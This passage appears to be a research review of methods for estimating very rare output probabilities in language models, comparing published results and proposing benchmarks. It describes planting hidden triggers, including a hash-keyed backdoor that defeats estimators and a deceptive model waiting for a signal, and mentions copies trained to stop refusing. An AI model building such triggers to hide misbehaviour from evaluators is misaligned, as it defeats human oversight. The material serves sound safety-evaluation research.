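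In Yang and colleagues' results for three tokens in a fixed order, a straight line through the numbers of samples for all five events has a slope of 0.31, but the slopes between neighbouring events are 0.30, 0, 0.42 and 0.53, from the most common to the rarest. Extending the overall line from the rarest event to a probability of 10⁻⁹ predicts about 10,000 samples, while extending the last segment predicts about 50,000.

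The slope of total compute for the same events is almost exactly zero because sampling still takes little compute compared with training, so the flat slope is not evidence of bounded relative error. If the number of samples keeps growing at a slope between 0.31 and 0.53, sampling will take as much compute as training at a probability somewhere between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹², and total compute will then start to rise. The slopes for samples and total compute should therefore appear separately.

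Wu and Hilton's targets range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, and the slope over that range can be very different from the slope in the limit. Suppose an estimator needs 1,000 + 10⁻⁶/p samples because it handles the main route well and a minor one no better than naive sampling. It needs about 1,000 samples at 10⁻⁵ and 2,000 at 10⁻⁹, a slope of 0.08. At 10⁻¹² it needs about a million, and its slope in the limit is 1. The shifted normal sampler has a slope of 0.04 over the same range and 0 in the limit, so the two would be hard to distinguish using data from this range.

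Measurement error adds to the uncertainty in the slope. If the required number of samples is uncertain by a factor of two at each end, the slope is uncertain by up to 0.15. That is more than the difference between an even and a two-to-one split, which is a factor of only 1.7 over four powers of ten. The targets in different bands are also different tokens, not one event made gradually rarer, so part of the slope may reflect which kinds of token are rare. Raising the logit threshold for a few individual targets would check this. If the slope within each target differs from the slope across targets, rarity alone doesn't explain the trend.

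## What the published comparisons found

Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation, while Parulekar and Liu found the opposite using the same models, input distributions and reference probabilities. Most of the other published comparisons study random replies to a fixed prompt. The largest gains over naive sampling come from that setting, where Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often.

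### Scores after the fitted correction

The table gives Wu and Hilton's scores after the fitted correction, averaged over their eight input distributions. The last three columns show the average squared log error converted into the factor by which an estimate is typically off.

| Method | Itakura–Saito loss, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical factor, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
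| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Position-by-position importance sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk importance sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

On each model, both measures rank the five methods in the same order, but that order changes with depth. The position-by-position sampler is best on the 1-layer model, the two importance samplers score nearly the same on the 2-layer model, and the random-walk sampler is clearly best on the 4-layer model.

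The evidence for this trend is stronger under squared log error than under Itakura–Saito loss. Between the 1-layer and 4-layer models, the difference in squared log error between the two samplers moves in the random walk's favour on seven of the eight distributions, and the average change is about three times its standard error. Under Itakura–Saito loss, the average change is only 1.6 times its standard error. The comparison also has only one trained model of each depth, so some of the change may come from chance differences between the models.

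Wu and Hilton suggest that deeper models respond more to combinations of tokens. The position-by-position sampler handles combinations badly because it scores each token by its average effect on the target's logit. The results on the icl distribution fit this explanation. From the 1-layer model to the 4-layer model, the position-by-position sampler's loss rises from 0.80 to 2.30, close to the constant guess's 2.50, while the random walk's loss falls from 1.23 to 0.55. The position-by-position sampler's best temperature also rises, from 0.45 to 3.34. A higher temperature makes the sampler follow its gradients less closely, so the gradients probably predict the target poorly in the 4-layer model.

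Across 24 combinations of model and distribution, the random walk has the lowest Itakura–Saito loss in 12, the position-by-position sampler in 11, and the decomposition in one (spanish on the 1-layer model). But the decomposition beats the position-by-position sampler in five combinations and the random walk in six, so someone who ran only one importance sampler could get a worse result than the decomposition gives.

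The decomposition's lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 on the 1-layer model to 0.46 on the 4-layer model. On the 4-layer model, the much simpler Gaussian fit did better than the decomposition on hex, camel and icl. Extra samples eventually stopped helping the decomposition. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the assumption that its two parts are independent, since enough samples would have made up for an uneven split between them.

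### The same methods without the correction

The next table compares the two papers' results for the 2-layer model on the four development distributions. Columns marked A give Wu and Hilton's Itakura–Saito loss after the correction. Columns marked B give Parulekar and Liu's near-symmetric loss (α = 1.5) for the raw estimates, without the correction. The two scales are different, so only the order within A or within B is meaningful.

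| Distribution | A: decomposition | A: position-by-position | A: random walk | B: decomposition | B: position-by-position | B: random walk | B: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hex | 2.77 | 2.67 | 1.50 | 66 | 1,141 | 137 | 273 |
| camel | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.06 | 93 | 726 | 948 | 28 |
| colon | 2.12 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 48 | 556 | 361 | 13 |
| if | 1.84 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 48 | 147 | 270 | 7 |

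Across all three models, these four distributions give 12 combinations. Without the scoring correction, the decomposition beats both importance samplers in all 12, but with it, at least one importance sampler beats the decomposition in each. The order of the two importance samplers is the same in both papers for every combination.

Estimates of zero explain most of the reversal. The correction turns a zero into something like an average guess, which adds little to the loss, whereas the shifted loss adds between about 30 and 3,400 for each zero. If the targets are spread evenly on a log scale, a method that always returned zero would have an average loss of about 720 in the B columns. The position-by-position sampler scored 1,141 on hex, and 1,520 on the same distribution with the 4-layer model. Its corrected losses in these two cases were only slightly better than those of the constant guess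 (2.67 against 2.88, and 2.31 against 2.48). Both papers' scores therefore suggest that the sampler failed on hex, but the shifted loss penalises the failure much more.

The bug in the decomposition's code can't explain the reversal. Wu and Hilton knew of minor bugs in the same part of the code and did not expect them to affect the results. Parulekar and Liu say their fix improves the method's performance. Scoring the old and new estimates with the same loss would settle this disagreement. But even if the fix had halved the decomposition's loss, the unfixed version would still have beaten both importance samplers in 11 of the 12 combinations.

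Differences in tuning may have contributed more. Parulekar and Liu reused the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had chosen to minimise Itakura–Saito loss on more common tokens. A temperature chosen to avoid zeros on rare tokens might have given the importance samplers better scores. Parulekar and Liu tuned their own splitting method extensively. In their tuning trials, fitting a normal distribution to the activations instead of a heavier-tailed one raised the loss by a median factor of 5.1.

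A constant guess is a useful check on all these raw scores, but Parulekar and Liu did not include one among their baselines. Answering 10⁻⁷ for every target is never off by more than a factor of 100, so the near-symmetric loss is at most 16.2 on any target and averages about 4.6 if the targets are evenly spread. Splitting and the decomposition both did worse on average, since the lowest average loss either reached on any model was 17.3.

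This comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because the constant guess relies on knowing that all the targets lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It still shows that the raw estimates are not yet reliable as absolute probabilities. After the correction, the decomposition and both importance samplers clearly beat the constant guess on average, so their estimates contain information about which tokens are rarer.

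Across the two papers, importance sampling gives more informative estimates than the decomposition when it finds inputs that trigger the target, but it often finds none. The decomposition usually gives a positive estimate, but it is often far too high. Splitting is less biased but more erratic. Which fault matters most depends on whether the user can calibrate the estimates and how much harm a false zero would do.

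The importance samplers may also have become faster since these tests. Yang and colleagues cite a workshop paper by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, *Optimizing importance sampling methods for rare output estimation in language models* (2026), as improving computational efficiency in Wu and Hilton's setting. Faster sampling would reduce the compute disadvantage of importance sampling when there are many targets. It would also allow more draws per target, so fewer estimates would be zero.

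### Training a copy of the model to produce the event

Yang and colleagues call their method Iterative Unalignment. It adds a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model and adjusts them over 300 steps. At each step for the single-token events, the copy generates 128 replies, and the training increases the average over those replies of

S − λ · Σₜ KLₜ.

Here S is the surrogate, the score that guides the copy towards the event. KLₜ measures how far the copy's next-token distribution at position t has moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. When Yang and colleagues kept λ fixed, too small a value let the copy concentrate on a few ways of producing the event, which led to severe underestimates, while too large a value left too few hits. The method therefore adjusts λ during training, then uses the trained copy as the proposal for importance sampling.

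The table shows how many samples naive sampling and the trained proposal need for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Each single-token row gives the geometric mean over ten events, and each of the other rows covers a single event. The figures don't include training.

| Event | Reply length | Probability | Naive samples | Samples from the trained proposal | Gain in samples |
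|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2 Small | 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000 |
| One token, GPT-2 Small | 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000 |
| One token, Gemma-2 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 135 million | 1,445 | 93,000 |
| Three tokens in order, GPT-2 Small | 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 |
| Three tokens in any order, GPT-2 Small | 10 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 |
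| Profanity score above 0.999, GPT-2 Small | 10 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 34,858 | 64 | 545 |
| Profanity score above 0.999, Gemma-2 | 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 47,311 | 384 | 123 |

The trained proposal needed fewer samples than naive sampling in 230 of the 235 single-token cases that Yang and colleagues included in this comparison, and at least 1,000 times fewer in 58% of them. For probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, the average gain on GPT-2 Small was more than a millionfold at every reply length. For probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on the same model, the proposal needed about 349 samples for ten-token replies, 255 for thirty-token replies, and three times the ten-token number for fifty-token replies. In that range, ten-token replies took about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is about five times as large, may be part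 of the reason.

The gains are much smaller when training compute is counted. For GPT-2 Small and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average compute-weighted gain was 1,750 for ten-token replies, 1,660 for thirty tokens and 949 for fifty. Over all 80 single-token events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, on both models, the median gain was 5,670, and the middle half of the gains lay between 1,560 and 16,100. The abstract gives a lower average of over 800, which matches the results for the more probable of the two bands, where the average gain stayed above 800 even at stricter accuracy levels.

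The gains for events with three tokens were much smaller, reaching at most 35 for a fixed order and 11 for any order once training is included. In six of the ten cases, naive sampling used less compute. The gains were smaller partly because these events are harder to estimate, but mostly because they are more probable. The rarest fixed-order event needed about three times as many samples as single tokens that were much rarer. If that event had been as rare as those single tokens and had needed no more compute, its gain would have been about 1,280 instead of 35. The profanity event in the table is also common enough on GPT-2 Small that naive sampling would reach the required accuracy before training finished.

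Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Two simpler versions train a single vector, added to either the activations or the logits, instead of changing the model's weights. Two others find the same kinds of vector with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates and shifts the search towards the highest-scoring ones, without using the model's gradients. On single-token events in fifty-token replies, the full method kept more of its gain than the simpler versions as the accuracy requirement became stricter. The cross-entropy versions gave no measurable gain over naive sampling on these events, although they had done well at some accuracy levels on shorter replies. Using gradients and changing the weights therefore both seem to help with long replies.

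### The comparison with Dorman and colleagues' sampler

Dorman and colleagues' sampler takes a random walk through complete replies instead of training a proposal. It changes part of a reply at each step, favouring replies with a higher score, and then corrects for that preference. In the original experiments, the score also defined the event, and the reference values came from naive sampling, which can't verify estimates of the smallest probabilities.

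Yang and colleagues therefore ran it on their own token events. It estimated the moderately common events accurately but found no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this failure to the method's small, local changes, which make it hard to reach isolated groups of replies that contain the token.

The sampler had no advantage on these events, but this result does not show that it is worse than naive sampling. Its compute budget was 1.38 times that of Iterative Unalignment. On GPT-2 Small, that would be enough to generate roughly 70,000 replies of ten tokens, or 130,000 of fifty, by naive sampling. For an event with probability 10⁻⁶, that many replies would usually also contain no hit.

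### Harmful and toxic replies

Other studies test events closer to real failures, but at higher probabilities. Yang and colleagues report that Angell and colleagues' sampler needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling for harmful replies with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues left this sampler and Twisted SMC out of their own comparison because both methods need to learn from examples of the event. Their results don't show how Iterative Unalignment would compare with either method on events common enough to provide those examples.

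Liu and colleagues compared those two methods with their weighted ensemble in the story test described earlier. The best version of the ensemble had the smallest spread across runs, but the gain is modest, since naive sampling would need about 2.2 times as many samples to match that spread.

### Which results can be compared

Only the first three rows of the table below use the same test problems, and each of them uses a different loss, so readers can compare only the order of the methods. The other rows have different events, accuracy measures and budgets. For example, the random-walk sampler's typical error on the 4-layer model is a factor of 5.3, measured over many targets after a correction that uses reference probabilities. Iterative Unalignment with 128 samples has an average quantile log error equivalent to a factor of 15 on its rarest GPT-2 events. That measure is close to a worst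 case over repeated runs on a single target, and it includes no correction. The two figures therefore don't show which method is more accurate.

The people who ran each comparison had usually developed the method that did best. The exceptions are that the decomposition beat splitting, and that naive sampling beat Iterative Unalignment on the more common events. No independent test with all the methods tuned equally carefully has yet confirmed any of these rankings.

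| Study | Source of randomness | Reference | Loss or measure | Budget | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | inputs | hits in 2³² samples | Itakura–Saito, after correction | about 65,536 model calls per target | position-by-position sampler on 1 layer, random walk on 4, nearly level on 2 |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | inputs | the same | near-symmetric shifted loss, raw estimates | similar model calls, plus splitting's work on activations | splitting on 1 and 4 layers, near tie with the decomposition on 2 |
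| Parulekar and Liu, α = 2 | inputs | the same | shifted loss that penalises underestimates more, raw estimates | the same | decomposition |
| Yang and colleagues, against naive sampling | replies | next-token probabilities, or hits for profanity | compute needed for a quantile log error of 1 | whatever each method needs, training included | Iterative Unalignment for the rarest events, naive sampling for the more common ones |
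| Yang and colleagues, against Dorman and colleagues | replies | next-token probabilities | whether the sampler finds hits, and quantile log error | 1.38 times as much compute for the older sampler | Iterative Unalignment below about 10⁻⁵ |
| Liu and colleagues, story test | replies | about 13 hits | spread over 40 runs | 14,336 samples per run | weighted ensemble with the best grouping |

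## What results on small models can show about larger ones

The largest model with verified probabilities near 10⁻⁹ in the published comparisons is Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Developers want estimates for much larger models that write much longer replies. Whether a result on a small model helps them depends on which of four claims they want it to support.

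### Four claims and the evidence each needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A method can fail | One failure on an event with a reliable reference, after ruling out bugs and bad luck | Whether larger models share the cause |
| A method can work | Accurate estimates on held-out events, made without the reference probabilities | How often it works on other events and models |
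| One method beats another | Equal compute, equally careful tuning, and many models and input distributions | Whether the order holds outside the range tested |
| The error will be similar on a larger model | Errors at several sizes that differ in little else, and a check at a larger size | Everything beyond the largest size checked |

Failures are the easiest results to establish on small models, and they are most informative about larger models when we know their cause. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is biased whenever its two parts depend on each other, and nobody has given a reason to expect them to become independent in a larger model. Anyone who wants to use the method on a larger model should therefore show first that the bias is small. The position-by-position sampler's poor results on hexadecimal strings are less informative, because they may be specific to that distribution.

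A single success shows only that a method can work. Yang and colleagues showed that a retrained copy of a model can give good estimates near 10⁻⁹, which was far from obvious beforehand. Their result doesn't show that the same training would work for estimating the probability that an agent deletes data, where the training signal would be much weaker.

For a claim that one method beats another on models in general, the number of models matters more than the number of targets. Suppose method A beats method B on all of m models drawn at random from some population. The 95% upper limit on the share of models where A would lose is

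1 − 0.05^(1/m),

the same formula as for a sample with no hits. The limit is 63% after three models, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. Testing thousands of targets on each model doesn't lower it. A very large model is also not a random draw from a population of small ones, so even 59 wins wouldn't settle the matter.

### Evidence from 1 to 4 layers

Wu and Hilton's three models differ mainly in depth, and the position-by-position sampler's average corrected loss rose with depth, from 1.37 to 1.70 to 1.92. If the losses differed only through luck in training, they would still rise with depth one time in six.

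Even if the rise is real, we can't extend it very far. The loss grew by about 0.28 for each doubling of the number of layers. At that rate, it would reach 2.6, the loss of the constant guess, at a little over 20 layers. The fitted correction would keep it from rising much further, so a corrected score is unsuitable for extrapolation because it can't show how bad the estimates are once they become useless.

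The proposed explanation may be a better guide than the curve. If deeper models respond more to combinations of tokens, as Wu and Hilton suggest, the sampler's gradients should become less reliable with depth. A researcher can test their reliability on a model of any size without knowing any rare probabilities, by replacing one token in each of many random inputs and comparing the actual change in the target's logit with the change predicted from the gradient. If the accuracy of these predictions explained the sampler's errors across many small models, measuring it on a large model would give some indication of whether the sampler would work there.

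### Evidence from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2

Yang and colleagues' method needed about 349 samples on GPT-2 Small and 1,445 on Gemma-2 to come within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, for single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in ten-token replies. Gemma-2 has about 22 times as many parameters, but these figures alone don't show that size caused the fourfold rise.

Besides its larger vocabulary, Gemma-2 had a different prompt and different training data. Its events were also about one and a half times as rare, judging by the number of naive samples needed. If the number of samples the trained proposal needs grows with the square root of rarity, the difference in rarity alone would raise that number by about a quarter.

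With only two models, every explanation fits the data perfectly, but the explanations can predict different results for a larger model. For a model with 70 billion parameters and Gemma-2's vocabulary, the predicted number of samples needed is about 6,600 if it follows a power of the parameter count, but stays at 1,445 if it follows a power of the vocabulary size. A third model with a different vocabulary, prompt and training set would add another unknown along with each new data point.

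The difference between the models is also no larger than some differences within one model. On GPT-2 Small, the method needed 4.3 times as many samples for fifty-token replies as for thirty-token replies in the same probability range.

Reply length may matter more than model size. Current large models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to such models by computing the weight over the reasoning and the answer together. But suppose the logarithm of each token's probability ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mismatch of about 10% per token. Over 2,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight would have a variance of 20, and a relative error of 10% would take about 5 × 10¹⁰ draws even if every draw produced the event. A proposal for such a model would have to match the original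 model much more closely at most tokens, and tests on replies of 10 to 50 tokens can't show whether training would achieve that.

### Events that no search can find

The main dispute about Wu and Hilton's results concerns events that their test set doesn't contain. Although importance sampling did better in their tests, they favour further work on activation extrapolation because finding inputs that trigger the event may be infeasible. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256 hashes, where searching for such inputs fails but treating the hash as random gives the probability immediately.

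Methods that don't depend on search could also be useful in training. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Training against an estimate based on activations might also reduce failures that nobody can find.

A sceptic can read the same experiments as a negative result for this research programme. The programme's ideas inspired the decomposition, which performed worse than a baseline that wasn't especially strong. ARC acknowledges that more advanced samplers, such as Twisted SMC, might have done better than the two it tested, and that it didn't implement them because it was more interested in extrapolation. On this reading, the case for extrapolation rests on a thought experiment.

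The sceptic can add that assuming independence is riskier with real inputs. Suppose a failure requires two unusual features in a prompt, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If they are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻⁸. If one in ten prompts with the first feature also has the second, the probability is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. This correlation comes from how people write prompts, so the model's weights may contain no trace of it. Wu and Hilton's input tokens were all independent, so the decomposition didn't face this problem, but it still performed worse than importance sampling.

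The negative reading is a fair description of the corrected scores, although the decomposition came out ahead on Parulekar and Liu's raw scores. But it goes too far as a judgement of the whole programme, because the experiments couldn't have tested the hash argument and so are not evidence for or against it. Every target had to occur at least five times in 2³² random inputs, so a search by ordinary sampling had already found examples of all of them, even though some were too hard for the importance samplers to find within their budgets.

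### Planting a trigger with a known probability

A fair test needs an event that search can't find within the budget and whose probability the researcher knows anyway. The researcher can build one with a block cipher, an encryption function that scrambles inputs of a fixed size so that no two inputs give the same result. Let the prompt contain 16 random hexadecimal digits, or 64 bits. A circuit in the network scrambles them with a fixed key and checks whether the first 30 bits of the result are all 1. Exactly 2³⁴ of the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs pass, so

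p = 2³⁴/2⁶⁴ = 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

with no sampling error. Training would be unlikely to discover such a circuit, so the researcher would have to set its weights by hand. The target should be a new token that the model outputs only when the check succeeds, because an existing token might also occur for other reasons.

An importance sampler gets no guidance toward hits here, because changing one digit of the input scrambles the whole result. With 65,536 draws, it would find a hit in about 0.006% of runs. An estimator that examined the 30 bits just before the final check would find each equal to 1 for about half of the inputs. Multiplying the 30 measured fractions would estimate p with a relative error of about 2%.

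Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods would probably fail this test. The decomposition uses only the activations just before the logits. If these encode only whether the check succeeded, they indicate a failed check in every sample and every synthetic pair, so the estimate is zero. If they instead encode how many of the 30 bits are 1, a normal fit to that number gives about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 23 times too high. The hash argument therefore supports estimators that follow the computation through the network, which neither extrapolation method in the experiments does.

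The test also lets the researcher vary how hard the search is without changing p. A block cipher repeats a simple scrambling step many times, and the researcher can choose how many steps to include. Gradients lead straight to the trigger when there are no steps, but are useless when all of them are included. The probability stays the same because each step maps different inputs to different outputs. A plot of error against the number of steps would show where importance sampling stops working and whether extrapolation is more accurate beyond that point.

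A different kind of planted trigger would defeat both types of estimator. Suppose there are 2³⁰ equally likely prompts. The developer secretly picks one, stores its SHA-256 hash in the network, and makes the network misbehave when a prompt's hash matches the stored one. The true probability is 2⁻³⁰, but an estimator that treats the hash as random would return 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Treating the hash as random is right only when nobody chose the target by hashing a possible input. A deceptive model that waits for one particular signal could resemble this case more than the first, so a benchmark should include both kinds of trigger and report them separately.

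Even good results on planted triggers would support only the claim that a method can work, because a hand-built circuit is much tidier than anything a network learns and its bits are independent by design.

### Partial checks on larger models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five models trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared estimates from 1,000 samples per request with references from 10,000 ordinary replies, and most estimates agreed well with the references. They left out every request whose reference was zero, so the check covered far fewer requests on the safer models.

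| Model | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 | Requests left out of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 82.1% |

The omitted requests are mostly those with the rarest harmful replies, which are the ones that need an estimator. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small to confirm by counting replies. Leaving out the zeros also distorts the comparison near the limit. If the true probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 39% of reference samples contain a hit, and the reference is then at least twice the true value. An exact estimator would therefore seem to underestimate the probability for the requests that are kept.

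The two Llama models come closest to a comparison of sizes within one family. But about 311 requests remain for the smaller model and 232 for the larger one, so a difference in average error could come from the difference in requests.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to ten open models and two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only prompts and replies, so outside researchers can use it on closed models. The steering that Angell and colleagues use requires access to the weights, which outside researchers don't have for those models. The method draws 200 standard normal numbers, converts them into a 40-token prompt using a small surrogate model, and measures the reply. One of the events studied is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The intermediate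 levels for this event are reply lengths, and a tenth of the samples pass each one.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, the estimate was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ after 3,700 evaluations. Naive sampling with that many prompts would produce fewer than one hit on average. Splitting would have a relative error of about 17% if the samples at each level were independent, but they are not, so the actual error is larger. The estimate reflects both the model and the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the original prompts.

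Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with naive sampling in four configurations, and in each the average of five splitting runs fell within naive sampling's 95% interval. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in those comparisons, and none of their main estimates is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. These results are good evidence that splitting can work on larger models for moderately rare events, but they provide very little evidence about how well it estimates probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

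Another approach uses altered copies of the model under test. One method mixes the logits of Qwen3-4B with those of a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. It measures how often the mixture complies at settings where compliance is common, then extrapolates to the unaltered model along a straight line on a log scale. Judged against 100,000 replies per request, it needed up to 30 times fewer replies than naive sampling to distinguish requests that led to compliance at least once from those that never did. But the score doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were accurate, because it depended only on how the method ranked the requests and would have been the same if every estimate had been a thousand times too high.

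### Forecasting from a small set of queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small number of queries to a much larger number on the same model. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the larger set from those in the smaller one. Angell and colleagues point out that estimating these probabilities by sampling takes so much compute that the forecasts use the probability of one fixed, handwritten reply as a substitute.

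Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to test how well each extreme-value distribution fits, check whether the evaluation queries capture the tail, and attach uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. They hope that, for many risks, past queries will be representative of future ones. A developer could check this during deployment by comparing the forecast maximum with the maximum observed so far.

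Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in all, and used a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but the test was easy because nearly every request in the other 70% also had a rewording in the 30%. The chance that a given request had no rewording in the 30% is about 1 in 7,500. Holding out whole requests would better test how the forecast handles new ones.

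None of these forecasts uses a small model to predict a larger one. But their largest errors come from cases unlike any in the evaluation set, and forecasts from small models to larger ones have the same problem.

### A study of transfer

A study of whether results on small models carry over to larger ones should use one family of models with the same vocabulary, training data and training method. Five of the models could range from 10 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the last. The researcher would use the results on these five to predict the results on two larger models, with about 10 billion and 41 billion parameters.

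The precision of a prediction for a larger model depends heavily on how many model sizes were tested. Suppose the logarithm of the number of samples a method needs rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, and individual models scatter around this line by a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude). The table gives the 95% prediction interval, in orders of magnitude each way, for a model two steps larger than the largest tested.

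| Sizes tested | Scatter estimated from the same models | Scatter known from repeated training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 9.2 | ± 1.4 |
| 5 | ± 1.6 | ± 1.0 |
| 8 | ± 1.0 | ± 0.8 |

Three model sizes are nearly useless on their own, because they provide almost no data for estimating the scatter around the line. Training several copies of the smallest models with different random seeds would help to estimate it, and takes much less compute than adding another large model. However, variation between seeds reflects only the randomness in training, and a larger model may depart from the line for other reasons.

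**Matching the events** is difficult because the same event rarely has the same probability on two models. With the same prompts, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of a 20,000-token reply as 0.39 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.004 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researcher should therefore use two sets of events. The first contains the same events at every model size, which shows what happens to a particular risk. The second contains 30 targets from each power of ten in probability, chosen anew at each size, which separates the effect of size from that of rarity. Planted triggers belong to both sets because their probability is the same in every model.

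**References of known error** are feasible even for the largest model if the events are single tokens in random replies. The first-hit calculation needed about as much computation as 18,000 ten-token replies to reach a relative error of 10% on the rarest Gemma-2 token. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the same number of replies from a model with 41 billion parameters would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A single modern accelerator can do that in minutes. Larger models may need more replies, and a pilot sample would show whether they do.

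Repeated runs of the estimators use most of the compute. Yang and colleagues say that measuring the spread for hundreds of events limited the size of the models they could study. On the two largest models, the researcher could use fewer events and run the estimator 59 times for each event, the minimum needed to claim factor-ten accuracy in 95% of runs.

**Fixing the predictions in advance** keeps the researcher from choosing a convenient trend afterwards. Before running anything on the two largest models, the researcher should publish the expected order of the methods in each power-of-ten band of probability, the expected number of samples needed to estimate a probability within a factor of ten, and an interval for each number. The researcher should also fix the tuning rules by then, including how much compute each method may spend on retuning at a new size. With four methods, a random guess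 gets the whole order right one time in 24. Neighbouring bands tend to give the same order, so six correct orders on one model are not six independent successes.

The researcher should also compare the predictions with a simple forecast that each method will need as many samples as it did on the 2.6-billion-parameter model. Unless the fitted trend is more accurate than this forecast on both larger models, the researcher has no grounds for extending the trend to a third.
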